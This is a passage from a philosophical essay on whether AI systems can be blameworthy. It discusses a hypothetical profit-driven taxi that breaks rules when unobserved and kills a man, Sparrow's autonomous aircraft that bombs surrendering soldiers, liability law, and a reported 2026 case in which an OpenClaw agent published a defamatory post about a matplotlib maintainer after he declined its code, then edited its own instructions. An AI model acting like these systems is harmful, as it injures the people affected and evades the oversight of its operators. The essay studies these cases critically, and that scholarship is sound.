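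It is also unclear whether any existing system has desires. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* tested language models that say they prefer some outcomes to others. The quality of their work changed when researchers urged them to try harder or gave them a role to play, but not when better work would have brought about an outcome they had said they preferred. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, argues that existing language models and reinforcement learning systems have no mental states at all, and so cannot act intentionally. If so, the argument about Tesber applies only to future machines.

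### Toddlers, psychopaths and nearby worlds

Small children and dogs also have desires but no desire to avoid killing, so the argument that Tesber is blameworthy may apply to them too. Altehenger and colleagues reply that biology prevents toddlers and dogs from having such a sophisticated desire, so there is no nearby world in which they have one. The lack of the desire therefore does not explain their behavior. They add that even if the argument did apply to toddlers, this would matter less than it seems, because blameworthiness in this sense does not justify punishment.

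If Travis had been born with a brain condition that made concern for others impossible, the first reply would excuse him for the same reason it excuses the toddler, because there would be no nearby world in which he wanted to avoid killing people. Yet he would be just as ruthless, and Altehenger and colleagues cite several theorists who hold that psychopaths can be blameworthy in this sense. Altehenger and colleagues could accept that some psychopaths share the toddler's excuse, or they could rely on their second reply, which seems safer.

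Machines pass the test too easily. It excludes the aliens because their help was never a realistic prospect, but the designers of a flexible machine could realistically have given it almost any desire. Suppose Tesber drives past a stranger who has missed his bus. Its designers could have made it want to offer free lifts, and then it would have stopped. But its lack of that desire hardly shows bad will. Altehenger and colleagues can answer that their test is only a necessary condition and that Tesber had no duty to offer lifts. But then we distinguish the two cases mostly by the moral difference between a missed bus and a man's life, and very little by the test.

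The test also conflicts with Frankfurt's argument that an agent can be responsible for something it could not have avoided. Suppose the company has installed a device that would take over the steering and drive on if Tesber started to spare the man. Tesber never does, so the device never acts. In the nearby worlds where Tesber wants to avoid killing, the device takes over and the man dies anyway. Tesber's lack of that desire therefore makes no difference to the man's death, so by the test it doesn't explain the death, and Tesber is excused even though the device did nothing. Altehenger and colleagues could adopt Fischer and Ravizza's solution of setting the device aside and asking what Tesber's own process would have done. Without a change like this, their account of attributability would require an alternative outcome after all.

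### Ruthlessness and where it came from

Hakli and Mäkelä's objection, that engineers gave a robot its values, applies to Tesber too. Altehenger and colleagues answer that if the objection is about basic desert, it does not affect a claim about attributability. If it is about attributability, they think it is mistaken. Travis may have become ruthless because of a bad childhood or because neuroscientists manipulated him, and that may make it unfair to punish him, but it doesn't make him any less ruthless. Calling someone ruthless is already a criticism, so if his act expresses ruthlessness, disapproval is fitting however he became ruthless.

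This is persuasive for traits that an agent has had for some time. It is less persuasive if the neuroscientists changed Travis a minute before he reached the lane. His friends might reasonably say that the act was ruthless but wasn't like him. So a trait's history can affect whether it belongs to the agent, even if it doesn't affect whether the trait is bad. Tesber is easier to judge in this respect if profit was its goal from the start, because its designers then had no earlier character to override.

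Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, argues that such an agent cannot truly be responsible. If the reward function that scores an agent's results ranks cheese above grapes, the agent will choose cheese unless it makes a mistake or does not know what its actions lead to. It also cannot learn a different reward function, because that function determines what counts as learning. Adding randomness would only make the agent less predictable. A second reward function for revising the first would also have to be fixed in advance.

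Sripada concludes that an agent with a bad reward function is not responsible for the bad things it does, and that the same would be true of people if their minds work this way. Sripada treats the question of whether they do as empirical and still open. The argument resembles Pereboom's but does not depend on determinism.

Altehenger and colleagues can accept nearly all of this. If no experience could change Tesber's aim of making a profit, that is a reason not to punish Tesber, but it hardly shows that Tesber was not ruthless. Sripada's argument does cast doubt on their suggestion that Tesber could have learned a desire to avoid killing. Sripada allows that an agent can become attached to new things, as when a boy who enjoys his father's company becomes a football fan. But the attachment has to grow out of something the agent already finds rewarding, and it is not clear that a taxi rewarded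 only for profit could come to value a stranger's life for its own sake.

Søvik (2022), in *How a non‑conscious robot could be an agent*, is more optimistic about such agents. On Søvik's theory, people start life without free will and gradually acquire some as they remember how their choices turned out and let those memories shape later choices. A robot without consciousness could do the same, provided the world is not deterministic. Sripada would presumably ask where the robot gets its standard for storing one result as good and another as bad.

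None of this shows that Tesber lacked free will in the choice sense. It had a goal, and List might well say that it had options and that its goal determined which one it took. Tesber had no control over the goal, but it apparently did not need any for attributability.

### Whether blame requires a conscious target

Many people would say that Tesber cannot be ruthless because it feels nothing. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, defends this view by imagining beings that behave exactly as people do but have no experiences. Suppose one is standing on a woman's foot, and she asks it to move because it is hurting her. It moves, but it has never felt pain, so Véliz doubts that it is responding to her reason. Véliz argues that a machine without feelings has values only as items on a list, perhaps weighted by importance, and that it has no desires and cannot act from good or ill will. This would refute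 the second premise of the argument about Tesber, as would Keshet's claim that a machine's states mean nothing to it. Altehenger and colleagues reject Véliz's view but do not answer it in detail.

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that a being could be a moral agent without having feelings. A lecturer can want a marker for the whiteboard without feeling anything in particular, so desires do not seem to require feelings. People can also understand that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although they have no idea what its suffering is like. Véliz answers that people have at least felt some pain themselves. Semler replies that if a being without feelings could explain why it was wrong to hurt someone, and offered to compensate the victim, it is unclear what a small amount of pain would add to its understanding. Semler admits that no such being exists, which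 makes the argument partly speculative.

Semler's argument concerns a robot that has moral concepts and both understands and responds to moral reasons, so it offers limited support for holding Tesber responsible. Semler says that toddlers are not moral agents because they lack moral concepts, and nothing in the story suggests that Tesber has any. Tesber may have registered the man only as an obstacle, much as Voyager registered Priya's cabin as blocks of wood. Travis knew that a life was at stake and did not care, but it is hard to call Tesber indifferent to the man's life if it could not represent that life as something that mattered. The case for holding Tesber responsible would be stronger if it could predict what the man's death would mean to him and his family, and gave that no weight.

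### Blame, appraisal and deserved protest

The blame Altehenger and colleagues have in mind is a negative judgment of the agent and disapproval of what it did, without anger or resentment. People do blame one another this way. Two people might disagree about whether a strike is the fault of greedy drivers or a stingy management, and each would be blaming someone without necessarily being angry. A critic could say that this is only appraisal, as when a reviewer calls a film dull, but "greedy" and "stingy" describe motives, which a film does not have. If Tesber has motives, calling it ruthless is also more than appraisal.

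If Angela Smith and Matthew Talbert are right that attributability is the only kind of moral responsibility, a ruthless Tesber would be responsible in every sense. Altehenger and colleagues find that implausible, so they treat attributability as one kind among several. They also distinguish whether blame is fitting from whether it is useful. In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems* (2024), Altehenger and Menges argue that blaming a machine can be worthwhile, but blame can do good even when its target is innocent.

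Vicens defends a kind of deserved protest that goes beyond appraisal but falls short of punishment. An example is protest against someone whose conduct reveals a deep prejudice against an ethnic group. To test whether people could deserve this without free will, Vicens adapts Caruso and Morris's all-knowing judge. The judge shows people the evil in what they did and condemns it, then reforms them without punishing anyone. The condemnation seems appropriate even if these people could not have acted otherwise. Making them suffer as payback would not be appropriate, and Vicens thinks only free will could make it so.

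Vicens separates what someone deserves from other reasons for or against a response. If a woman who is always late blames her husband for making them late, her blame is out of place because she is a hypocrite, but her hypocrisy doesn't affect what he deserves. Vicens leaves open whether deserved protest is a form of blame. Protest against people who lack free will may be blame if there are several kinds of moral responsibility, but not if there is only one kind and it requires free will.

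Altehenger and colleagues take no position on whether machines deserve anything in the basic sense. Vicens writes only about people, but the argument extends to Tesber. If the killing showed what Tesber cared about, Vicens's reasoning implies that Tesber would deserve protest in the basic sense, even after the company had scrapped it and protest could make nobody safer.

One objection is that people also protest against monuments to slave traders, although a statue deserves nothing. They are protesting against the people who put it up or keep it there. Protest against Tesber might likewise be meant for the company that gave Tesber the goal of making a profit. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), in its mathematical treatment of reward, similarly distinguishes between goals as an agent's desires and goals as its designer's desires. If the desire for profit belongs only to the company,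 then the company is ruthless and Tesber is not.

But the company may have wanted only a profitable taxi that obeyed the law. Tesber learned for itself that the rules were worth breaking when nobody was watching, and it checked on its passengers before it ran the man over. The company could then be guilty of carelessness, but any ruthlessness would be Tesber's.

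## An autonomous weapon that kills soldiers who have surrendered

The family of the man Tesber ran over could call the taxi ruthless, but they would probably also want somebody punished. In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) asks whom people could fairly punish when a machine does something that would be a war crime if a person did it.

In his example, an aircraft piloted by an AI system bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and made clear that they want to surrender. The aircraft knows what the bomb will do, and it has not mistaken its target or misunderstood its orders. It also has reasons for the attack. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or it wants to avenge robots that the enemy destroyed.

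Sparrow thinks an army may kill people in war only if someone can be responsible for their deaths. Otherwise, he argues, the army treats its enemies like vermin. He also thinks the relatives of the dead have a right to know who is responsible and what that person's reasons were. He concludes that it is wrong to use such a weapon if nobody can fairly be held responsible for what it does.

### Programmers, commanders and the aircraft

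If the programmers were negligent, they are to blame. But they may have warned the army that the aircraft might attack the wrong people. The aircraft also learns from experience, so its decision may depend more on what it has learned than on their code. Sparrow says blaming the programmers would then be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The officer who sent the aircraft is a more natural candidate for responsibility. An officer who fires artillery accepts that some shells will land off target, and he is responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow thinks the comparison fails once a weapon chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence but do not determine what it does. He compares such weapons to child soldiers. An officer who sends a child to assassinate someone does not control her, even though she may be more likely to kill the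 right person than a bomb dropped from a great height. She is also too young to be responsible for what she does.

Sparrow relies here on the claim that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for its actions. This claim is too strong, because a gangster who hires a killer is responsible for the murder, and so is the killer. The officer's position is different because he did not want the surrendering soldiers dead. But if he knew that the aircraft had done the same thing in an exercise and sent it anyway, he was reckless, even if the aircraft chose freely. Sparrow's argument is strongest for an officer who had good grounds to trust the weapon.

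An army could avoid the problem by requiring a person to approve every strike. Sparrow expects armies to eventually drop this rule, since combat is becoming too fast for human decisions and an enemy can attack the communication link between that person and the weapon.

He leaves open whether the aircraft has free will. He says the topic is too large for his paper, and that the sense in which the aircraft "could" attack the wrong people must remain somewhat mysterious. The officer's excuse doesn't depend on the answer, because he may have no control over a machine even if its every decision is determined, just as a sailor has no control over the weather.

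### The responsibility gap and the retribution gap

Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in 2004. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2023) summarises his argument that the people who design, own or use a learning machine have only limited control over it, because its behaviour changes over time and is hard to predict. They are therefore blameless for some of the harm it does. Blaming the machine seems to make little sense, so nobody can justly be held responsible for that harm.

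Ordinary accidents can also cause harm that is nobody's fault. Kneer and Christen mention a driver whose wheel comes off although she has had her car checked regularly. Few people would say that someone ought to be blamed for the damage. Sparrow's case is more troubling because the soldiers died from what looks like a decision to kill them.

John Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), separates the question of who should compensate the victims from that of whom to punish. He thinks the law can solve the first, for example by making companies pay regardless of fault or by setting up insurance funds. The second is harder because of what retribution requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014), retributivists believe that serious wrongdoers deserve to suffer in proportion to their wrongs, that it is good in itself if they do,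 and that nobody may intentionally punish the innocent.

Danaher argues that as robots become more common, they will cause more harm, and people will want to punish someone for it. In experiments, people punish those who break a group's rules even when doing so leaves them worse off, and they tend to punish more blameworthy offenders more severely. But a robot probably lacks the mental states that would make it culpable, and its makers may have neither intended the harm nor been reckless. Even if the makers were somewhat at fault, a large team would share the blame, and no member's share would match the gravity of a death. The result is a retribution gap, in which people want to punish someone but no one deserves the punishment.

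The psychological evidence is less clear than Danaher suggests. Kneer and Christen point out that many psychologists think punishment serves social purposes, and that the data are mixed. But Danaher's argument requires only that the desire for retribution be widespread, which is hard to deny. He notes that after the 2008 financial crisis, fining banks did not satisfy people who wanted to see bankers punished.

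Danaher concedes that a strict retributivist should see no gap, since nobody who deserves punishment has escaped it. But he worries that when people want to punish and have no proper target, they may punish someone who doesn't deserve it. He cites Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese commander executed for war crimes that his troops committed in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes. A manufacturer might also make its robots look more human so that people blame the robots instead of the company.

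### A free machine that nothing can harm

Sparrow's reason for excusing the aircraft is quite different from his reasons for excusing the people. He says holding an agent morally responsible means treating it as a fit target for blame and hence for punishment, and that punishment has to make the wrongdoer suffer. The army could lock the aircraft in a hangar, send electric shocks through its damage sensors, or destroy it. Sparrow thinks none of these would be punishment unless the aircraft suffered, although they might satisfy a desire for revenge.

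This objection would still apply if the aircraft were free. Suppose it could have spared the soldiers, understood why killing them was wrong, and acted on values that it had formed for itself and could have given up. Suppose also that nothing determined its choice, since some readers think freedom requires that. The aircraft would then have free will in the choice sense. It would also have free will in the responsibility sense, because that means having the control needed for responsibility, and the ability to suffer is not a kind of control. But if nothing could go badly for the aircraft, it still could not be punished.

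A horse that kicks a man to death is excused for the opposite reason. It can suffer, but it cannot govern itself by moral reasons. If engineers gave the aircraft the horse's capacity for pain and nothing else, the aircraft would be no more responsible than the horse.

An agent can deserve a punishment that nobody can inflict. A murderer who dies of a heart attack straight after his crime still deserved prison. But prison would have been bad for him if he had lived, and if nothing could ever be bad for the aircraft, it is hard to say what it would deserve. The same difficulty arises for blame on McKenna's account of basic desert, which requires that blame be able to harm its target. It does not arise for attributability, because the argument that Tesber was ruthless does not depend on whether anything could harm it.

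Whether a machine deserves blame may therefore depend on what counts as harm. Altehenger and Menges list four possibilities: an event harms someone if it causes a painful experience, frustrates a desire, sets back an interest or lowers the person's quality of life. They doubt that blame does any of these to current AI systems.

The aircraft's sensors can detect a damaged wing, and its software can respond by flying the aircraft home. This is not pain unless the aircraft feels something. Altehenger and Menges think that current and near-future systems plausibly lack conscious experience. If they are right, shocks to the sensors would produce readings but no pain.

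Altehenger and Menges are much more willing to believe that machines have desires, but they see no reason to think that blame generally frustrates those desires. Most people want others to think well of them, so blame frustrates a desire they have. But an aircraft that wants only to destroy enemy vehicles can go on doing so whatever anyone thinks of it.

Punishment could affect the aircraft more than blame does. The air force could ground it, which would frustrate its desire to destroy vehicles, but it is unclear whether this would harm it. Many people think that a man whose wife secretly despises him is worse off even if he never finds out, which suggests that a frustrated desire can be a harm without causing distress. But we already think that the man's life can go well or badly, and we don't know whether anything can go well or badly for the aircraft.

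A machine needs oil, so in a loose sense oil is good for it, but Sparrow would not accept this as the kind of interest that punishment requires. A grieving relative who asked whether the aircraft had been punished enough would not be satisfied to hear that its gears were grinding for lack of oil.

Sparrow offers a useful test for all of these. Suppose the air force grounds the aircraft for a year and then discovers that another aircraft dropped the bomb. If the grounding was a punishment, the air force has seriously wronged the aircraft and owes it compensation. Most people would think the air force had only wasted a year of an expensive machine's working life.

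He also says that a machine must be able to express its suffering in ways that convince us it is real. This condition is less reasonable, because the suffering itself would make punishment possible, and expressing it only gives us evidence of it. A machine might be unable to show that it suffers, and a system trained on human writing might plead for mercy without suffering.

If an aircraft met Sparrow's conditions, people would have to care about its suffering and mourn its death, so it would be another soldier whose life the army was risking. Armies want autonomous weapons partly to avoid such losses. It would also be perverse to build a machine that can suffer just so that there is somebody to punish.

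The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues, in reply to Sparrow, that there may be reasons to punish such machines. Some purposes of blame and punishment, such as changing future behaviour, may not require suffering.

### Whether the retribution gap survives doubts about retribution

In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. People near Phoenix later threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, but the vans belonged to Waymo, which had nothing to do with her death. In *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, Steven Kraaijeveld (2019) admits that nobody can be certain what motivated the attacks, but he thinks they show how a desire for retribution can lead people to attack the wrong target.

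Kraaijeveld argues that such desires do not justify punishment, using an argument from the philosopher Isaac Wiegman:

1. Anger makes people feel that punishing a wrongdoer is right regardless of its consequences.
2. Humans evolved to feel this because punishing wrongdoers had useful consequences, such as deterrence.
3. They would therefore feel it whether or not punishment had any value apart from its consequences.
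4. So the feeling is no evidence that punishment has such value.

If this is right, people who feel that someone must suffer for Herzberg's death have no reason to trust the feeling, and Kraaijeveld says there may be no retribution gap. He does not claim to have refuted retributivism, since other arguments might support it. The argument also applies to human wrongdoers, so it casts doubt on McKenna's judgment that a world is better if a person who makes a racist remark feels the anger of others, though McKenna could still appeal to his comparison with grief.

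This only partly answers Danaher, who had already accepted that no deserved punishment is missing. His gap depends on people wanting retribution, and they can go on wanting it after learning where the desire came from. Kraaijeveld recognises this and suggests that people train themselves not to act on the desire, for example by rehearsing the thought that retribution is not the right response when a robot causes harm and they cannot find a culprit. The advice is sensible, but it treats the gap as a practical problem of managing anger and does not close it.

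### Whether there are too many responsible people

Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that the real difficulty is that too many people are responsible. He begins with Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver would be callous to say that the death was bad luck and nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the driver owes the child's parents an answer, even if he can say only that he did his best and failed.

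On this account, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if she did nothing wrong. If an autonomous lorry kills someone, the engineers who wrote its software, the team that tested it, the officials who checked that it met the rules and the person using it may all have to answer for the death. In Sparrow's case, the officer and the programmers could owe the soldiers' families an explanation.

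This is a broader sense of answerability than the usual one. David Shoemaker, for example, denies that the lorry driver is answerable, because the accident does not reflect his judgment. One might accept that the driver must speak to the parents as a matter of decency, without holding him responsible for the death.

Under Kiener's proposal, the families also get less than Sparrow thinks they deserve. The officer can say why he sent the aircraft, but if it acted for its own reasons, he cannot give those reasons as his own. Because Kiener separates answerability from blame, many people may owe an explanation even though nobody deserves punishment, so the abundance he describes could exist alongside Danaher's gap.

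Sven Nyholm denies that automated cars create such gaps, because he sees their driving as a collaboration with people who remain responsible. Roos de Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, replies that it is often unclear how to divide responsibility among them. This leaves a practical problem even if Nyholm is right that somebody is always responsible.

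### How California assigns liability

Courts have to decide who pays for harm even when philosophers disagree about who is responsible. California's AB 316 limits the defenses a defendant can raise when an AI system is involved. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46* (2025).

Under FindLaw's text of the *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If Omar sued his lender in California over the second loan, for instance, the lender could not defend itself by saying that the model had recommended the loan autonomously.

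Under the law's two exceptions, a defendant may still raise any other defence, including evidence about what caused the harm or whether it was foreseeable, and may present evidence that someone else was partly at fault. The Senate added these clarifications, according to the California Legislature's final analysis. TechNet, an industry group, had warned that the original bill risked making companies liable for any harm allegedly linked to AI.

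The exceptions matter because Omar would still have to prove his case. In an ordinary negligence claim, he would have to show that the lender failed to take reasonable care and that this caused his loss. The lender could reply that it had tested the model thoroughly and could not have foreseen such bad advice. That permitted defence is close to the forbidden one, that the model acted on its own, and courts will have to decide how to distinguish them. AB 316 therefore does not guarantee that anyone will pay for Omar's loss.

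The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found no examples of a defendant winning with the forbidden defence. Air Canada had tried a similar defence in British Columbia. Its chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-price ticket to travel to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. The airline refused to pay and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt $812.02.

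The California law defines AI systems as having varying levels of autonomy, and only stops defendants from using that autonomy as an excuse. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) goes further, stating that "AI are not responsible actors" but tools that people use. This view may have motivated the law, but courts can apply the law without accepting it. A judge who agreed with List that the lending model had free will would still have to reject the same defence.

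Liability also does not show that the lender is morally to blame. The Senate Judiciary Committee says the two main purposes of liability are to give injured people some recourse and to encourage others to take care. Both can justify making someone pay who did nothing wrong. For example, the owner of a dangerous animal may have to pay for an injury even if she took every precaution, and the court does not ask whether the animal chose to bite. The lender might also have been careless and still win because Omar could not prove that its carelessness caused his loss.

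Making people pay compensation also doesn't show that the machine is not to blame. When an employee negligently injures a customer at work, the employer may have to compensate the customer, but the employee can still be to blame.

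## An AI agent that attacked a programmer in public

Someone harmed by an AI system can sue only if she can identify a person to sue. In February 2026, an AI agent published an attack on the programmer Scott Shambaugh. The person running the agent came forward about a week later, but did so anonymously.

Shambaugh volunteers as a maintainer of matplotlib, free graph-drawing software downloaded about 130 million times a month. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) explains that the project accepts new code only if a human who understands it is involved. The agent, which went by MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people give a language model a personality and leave it to work online with little supervision. The agent proposed a small change to make matplotlib faster. Shambaugh declined it because the project had set that task aside for human beginners.

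The agent looked up Shambaugh's past work and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom". It called him a hypocrite because matplotlib had accepted a 25% speed-up from him, while he had turned down the agent's 36% speed-up. Shambaugh says the post also presented invented details as facts. In a second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent listed lessons including "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back".

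The agent then apologised in a post that Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned* (2026) preserves, calling its response "personal and unfair" and promising to read projects' rules in future. But it left the attack online, even though it could apparently have removed it, since it had already deleted one of its own comments to correct a link.

The operator described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. According to the statement Shambaugh reproduces, the operator usually answered the agent's questions about other people's comments with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and claimed to have told the agent afterwards only to "act more professional". One clause of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say", apparently missing a "not". The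 Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes an apology that begins with "if", and points out that the operator never explained why the agent was left running for six days after the attack.

The operator also published the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down", but also "Don't be an asshole". Nothing in it called for attacks on anyone. The agent could edit the file, and the operator does not know when "Don't stand down" appeared in it.

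It is uncertain who decided on the attack. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. His evidence includes a record of the agent's activity, which continued day and night for 59 hours. The attack came eight hours in. But the operator is anonymous, and nobody else has seen the agent's full logs.

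### Pereboom's protest and the comparison with quarantine

Pereboom understands blame as a moral protest that aims at protection, reconciliation and moral formation, and that does not depend on basic desert. In *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, Gogoshin (2024) notes that Pereboom would replace resentment with responses such as sorrow and disappointment, and that these work only on an agent that responds to reasons.

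If Nora had written the attack, Shambaugh could have explained to her why it was unfair. He would have hoped that she would see this, take the post down and think more carefully before publishing another. She would need only the freedom to learn from criticism to do this.

When protest is not enough, Pereboom justifies restraint by comparing it with quarantine. A health authority may isolate a woman with a deadly infection, even though she did nothing to deserve it, because other people have a right to protection. For the same reason, the state may detain a dangerous man although he does not deserve to suffer. The comparison also sets limits. The state may not isolate people for having a cold or hold anyone longer than the danger lasts, and it owes those it confines decent conditions and help to recover. Caruso adds that public health includes preventing disease, so the state should also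 address the causes of crime.

Pereboom and Caruso developed this account for people, but its first aim extends easily to Rathbun. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and it stopped being active on GitHub, where it had submitted its code. The need to protect others could justify shutting it down whether or not it had free will in either sense. A milder measure, such as requiring the operator to approve every post about a named person, might also have worked. If Rathbun were human, Pereboom would insist on the milder measure, because confinement would harm her. It is unclear whether shutdown harmed the agent. If it didn't, shutting it down was more like recalling a faulty car than quarantining a person.

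Caruso's emphasis on prevention may matter more here. Shambaugh says OpenClaw is on hundreds of thousands of personal computers, so stopping one agent protects few people. OpenClaw's standard personality file encourages agents to have opinions and rewrite the file as they learn who they are. Changing that file could prevent attacks by agents that nobody has complained about yet.

### Addressing an agent or repairing a tool

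In a comment that Shambaugh quotes, the agent wrote that a boss can correct, retrain or dismiss a human subordinate, and asked what an operator can do to an agent beyond adding a note to its instructions. People can object in conversation to what an agent did, change its instructions, retrain the model behind it, or shut it down.

Objecting in a conversation comes closest to addressing an agent, because it gives the agent reasons and lets it respond. The apology may have been a response to those reasons. But the operator also told the agent after the attack to be more professional, which may have prompted the apology. The apology, like Claude's to Baude, may also only follow the pattern of human apologies. Outsiders can't tell which of these produced it.

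A change to the instructions lasts longer. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that the software puts the personality file into the model's prompt each time the agent wakes. If the operator added a rule against writing about named people, the model would have to interpret the rule and apply it to new cases, so adding it would be more like giving an employee an order than adjusting a machine. But an employee can follow such an order without seeing what was wrong with the attack. It would be closer to moral formation if the agent considered Shambaugh's objections and wrote the rule itself. However, Shambaugh thinks the agent's own edits may also have helped make it combative.

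Retraining adjusts a model's parameters without having to persuade it of anything, so it looks more like repair. It can still produce an agent that responds better to reasons, as a good upbringing can. Here it would have been hard to know which model to retrain, because the operator switched between models from several companies. Retraining one company's model would have changed many other people's agents, and Rathbun could have carried on with the other models.

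Shutting the agent down neither persuades nor repairs it. It only protects other people.

The results could help distinguish moral formation from a narrow fix. For example, a magazine editor might later reject an article by the agent. If the agent had understood why its attack on Shambaugh was unfair, it should not attack the editor either, but it might if it had only learned a rule against insulting people who maintain software.

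Moral formation and reconciliation also require something that lasts. The agent's personality file included the line "Each session, you wake up fresh" and described its files as its memory. A different company's model could therefore be running as Rathbun the next day, reading the same files. Reform would still be possible, just as a firm can keep a promise after everyone who made it has left, because their successors read the records and treat the promise as binding. In later sessions, Rathbun could likewise have kept its promise to read projects' rules, if the promise was in its files and the models acted on it. Shambaugh reports no further attacks, but the agent was active for only a few more days, too short a time to show that it had reformed.

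For reconciliation, Shambaugh would also need some reason to trust the agent again. Taking down the attack would have been an obvious first step. He doesn't seem to have expected much of a relationship with the agent, since he says he wrote his reply to it mostly for future agents that might read the page.

### What blaming the agent can achieve

Altehenger and Menges argue that people have some reason to blame AI systems if doing so still has enough of blame's useful effects, though other reasons may outweigh this one. They do not count retribution, which they doubt is valuable, among these effects.

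One effect of blame is to change behaviour. A system might learn from blame directly, or a human supervisor might review complaints and reprogram it. Altehenger and Menges think this could be easier than changing a person, because a well-programmed machine would not respond to blame by blaming its critics. But machines do not have this restraint automatically. Rathbun responded with a public accusation when Shambaugh had only declined its code.

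Blame can also start a moral conversation. Altehenger and Menges doubt that current systems can take part in one, because these systems cannot explain or justify their decisions. But people still discuss the actions of dead slaveholders and learn from doing so. Rathbun did offer reasons for its attack, but they may not be accurate, since Claude gave a false account of how it added two numbers. Programmers could discuss among themselves whether the attack was fair without relying on Rathbun's explanation.

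Two further effects of blame depend even less on the target. People who protest put on record that someone should not have been treated as they were, and they can do this even against a dictator who will never hear of it. People who blame also signal which norms they accept and show the victim that they are on his side. This support mattered to Shambaugh because about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent. He said this generally happened when people had followed a link to the agent's blog instead of reading his account or the full discussion.

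Finally, Altehenger and Menges draw on T. M. Scanlon's view that blame adjusts a relationship after someone has damaged it. Scanlon's example is a ferry company that loses its licence after a fatal accident because people no longer have grounds to trust it. Matplotlib's maintainers could similarly refuse all further code from Rathbun. This would partly be a form of protection, but it would also respond to the agent's failure to meet a standard they reasonably expect of contributors.

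Protest and signalling would have worked just as well if the operator had secretly written every word and people had blamed the agent by mistake. We therefore can't infer from their success whether the agent was free, or even whether it acted. Altehenger and Menges would agree, since they distinguish the usefulness of blame from blameworthiness. Whether the attack showed anything bad about the agent is a question about attributability, as it was for the taxi Tesber.

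They add that the usual moral objection to blaming the innocent is that it hurts them unfairly, and that this objection does not apply if blame cannot hurt the target. Another objection is that someone who calls the agent spiteful is making a claim about it that she does not believe if she thinks the agent has no attitudes. She can avoid this by protesting only against the post, but then it is less clear that she is blaming the agent.

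### Blame as a diagnostic signal

Gogoshin, a philosopher at the University of Helsinki, asks whether the benefits of blame are worth protecting. Gogoshin assumes that AI systems cannot be morally responsible and reduces the purposes of holding people responsible to two main ones, preventing harm by getting people to behave well and getting wrongdoers to repair the harm they cause. Blame often serves these purposes badly. A driver may keep to the speed limit only to avoid a fine, and an apology may repair nothing. Rathbun, for example, apologized but left the post up.

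Gogoshin borrows an alternative from Bruce Waller, who describes how Toyota once fired workers for mistakes on the assembly line, so workers hid small defects, which grew into large ones. When Toyota began to welcome reports of mistakes and look for their causes, the quality of its cars improved. Waller says air traffic control reduced its error rate in a similar way. Gogoshin wants the people an AI system will affect to have control before anyone uses it, which means knowing how often it fails and agreeing to its role.

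On this approach, public blame of an AI system could still help diagnose a problem. People's anger would be a reason to investigate, but investigators wouldn't assume that the system was the cause. The supervisor whom Altehenger and Menges imagine reviewing complaints would be using blame in this way. This use of blame doesn't require the system to be free.

Shambaugh did something similar when he told the unknown operator that he was not upset, offered anonymity, and asked which model and personality file the agent had used, because people needed to understand the failure. The operator eventually shared the file. A reader answered another of Shambaugh's appeals by showing him how to reconstruct the agent's activity. Waller would probably see this as evidence that people disclose more when they are less afraid of punishment. But the operator never had to answer for the experiment under their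 own name.

Blame is an unreliable signal because it depends on publicity. Shambaugh understood how such agents work and had time to write a long reply the same day. Someone without his knowledge might have suffered a worse attack and drawn less attention to it. A developer who counted complaints would also have found many people blaming Shambaugh. Complaints can therefore help a developer decide what to investigate, but they aren't enough to establish what went wrong.

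### Whether the people behind the agent escape blame

People may worry that blaming an AI system lets its makers or users escape blame. Altehenger and Menges give three replies. The reason to blame the system may be outweighed, in which case people should blame only the company. Sometimes no human is blameworthy, so nobody escapes blame. Sometimes a victim needs support immediately, while the real culprit is out of reach.

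The last reply fits the first week after the attack, when nobody knew who the operator was. Even then, people could have supported Shambaugh by condemning the post and whoever was behind it. The second reply fits badly because the operator gave the agent a blog, told it to answer people without asking, and left it running after the attack. On the operator's own account, this was at least careless.

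The operator's statement shows how people might escape responsibility for what their agents do. The operator says they do not know why MJ Rathbun "decided" to publish the attack, which draws attention to the agent's choice and away from their own choice to leave it unsupervised. Similar questions arise for the companies whose models the agent used. Shambaugh says ChatGPT and Claude refuse to write such attacks when people ask for them through the companies' websites. Calling Rathbun vindictive does not explain which model wrote this one or why it didn't refuse, and it would be useful to know both.

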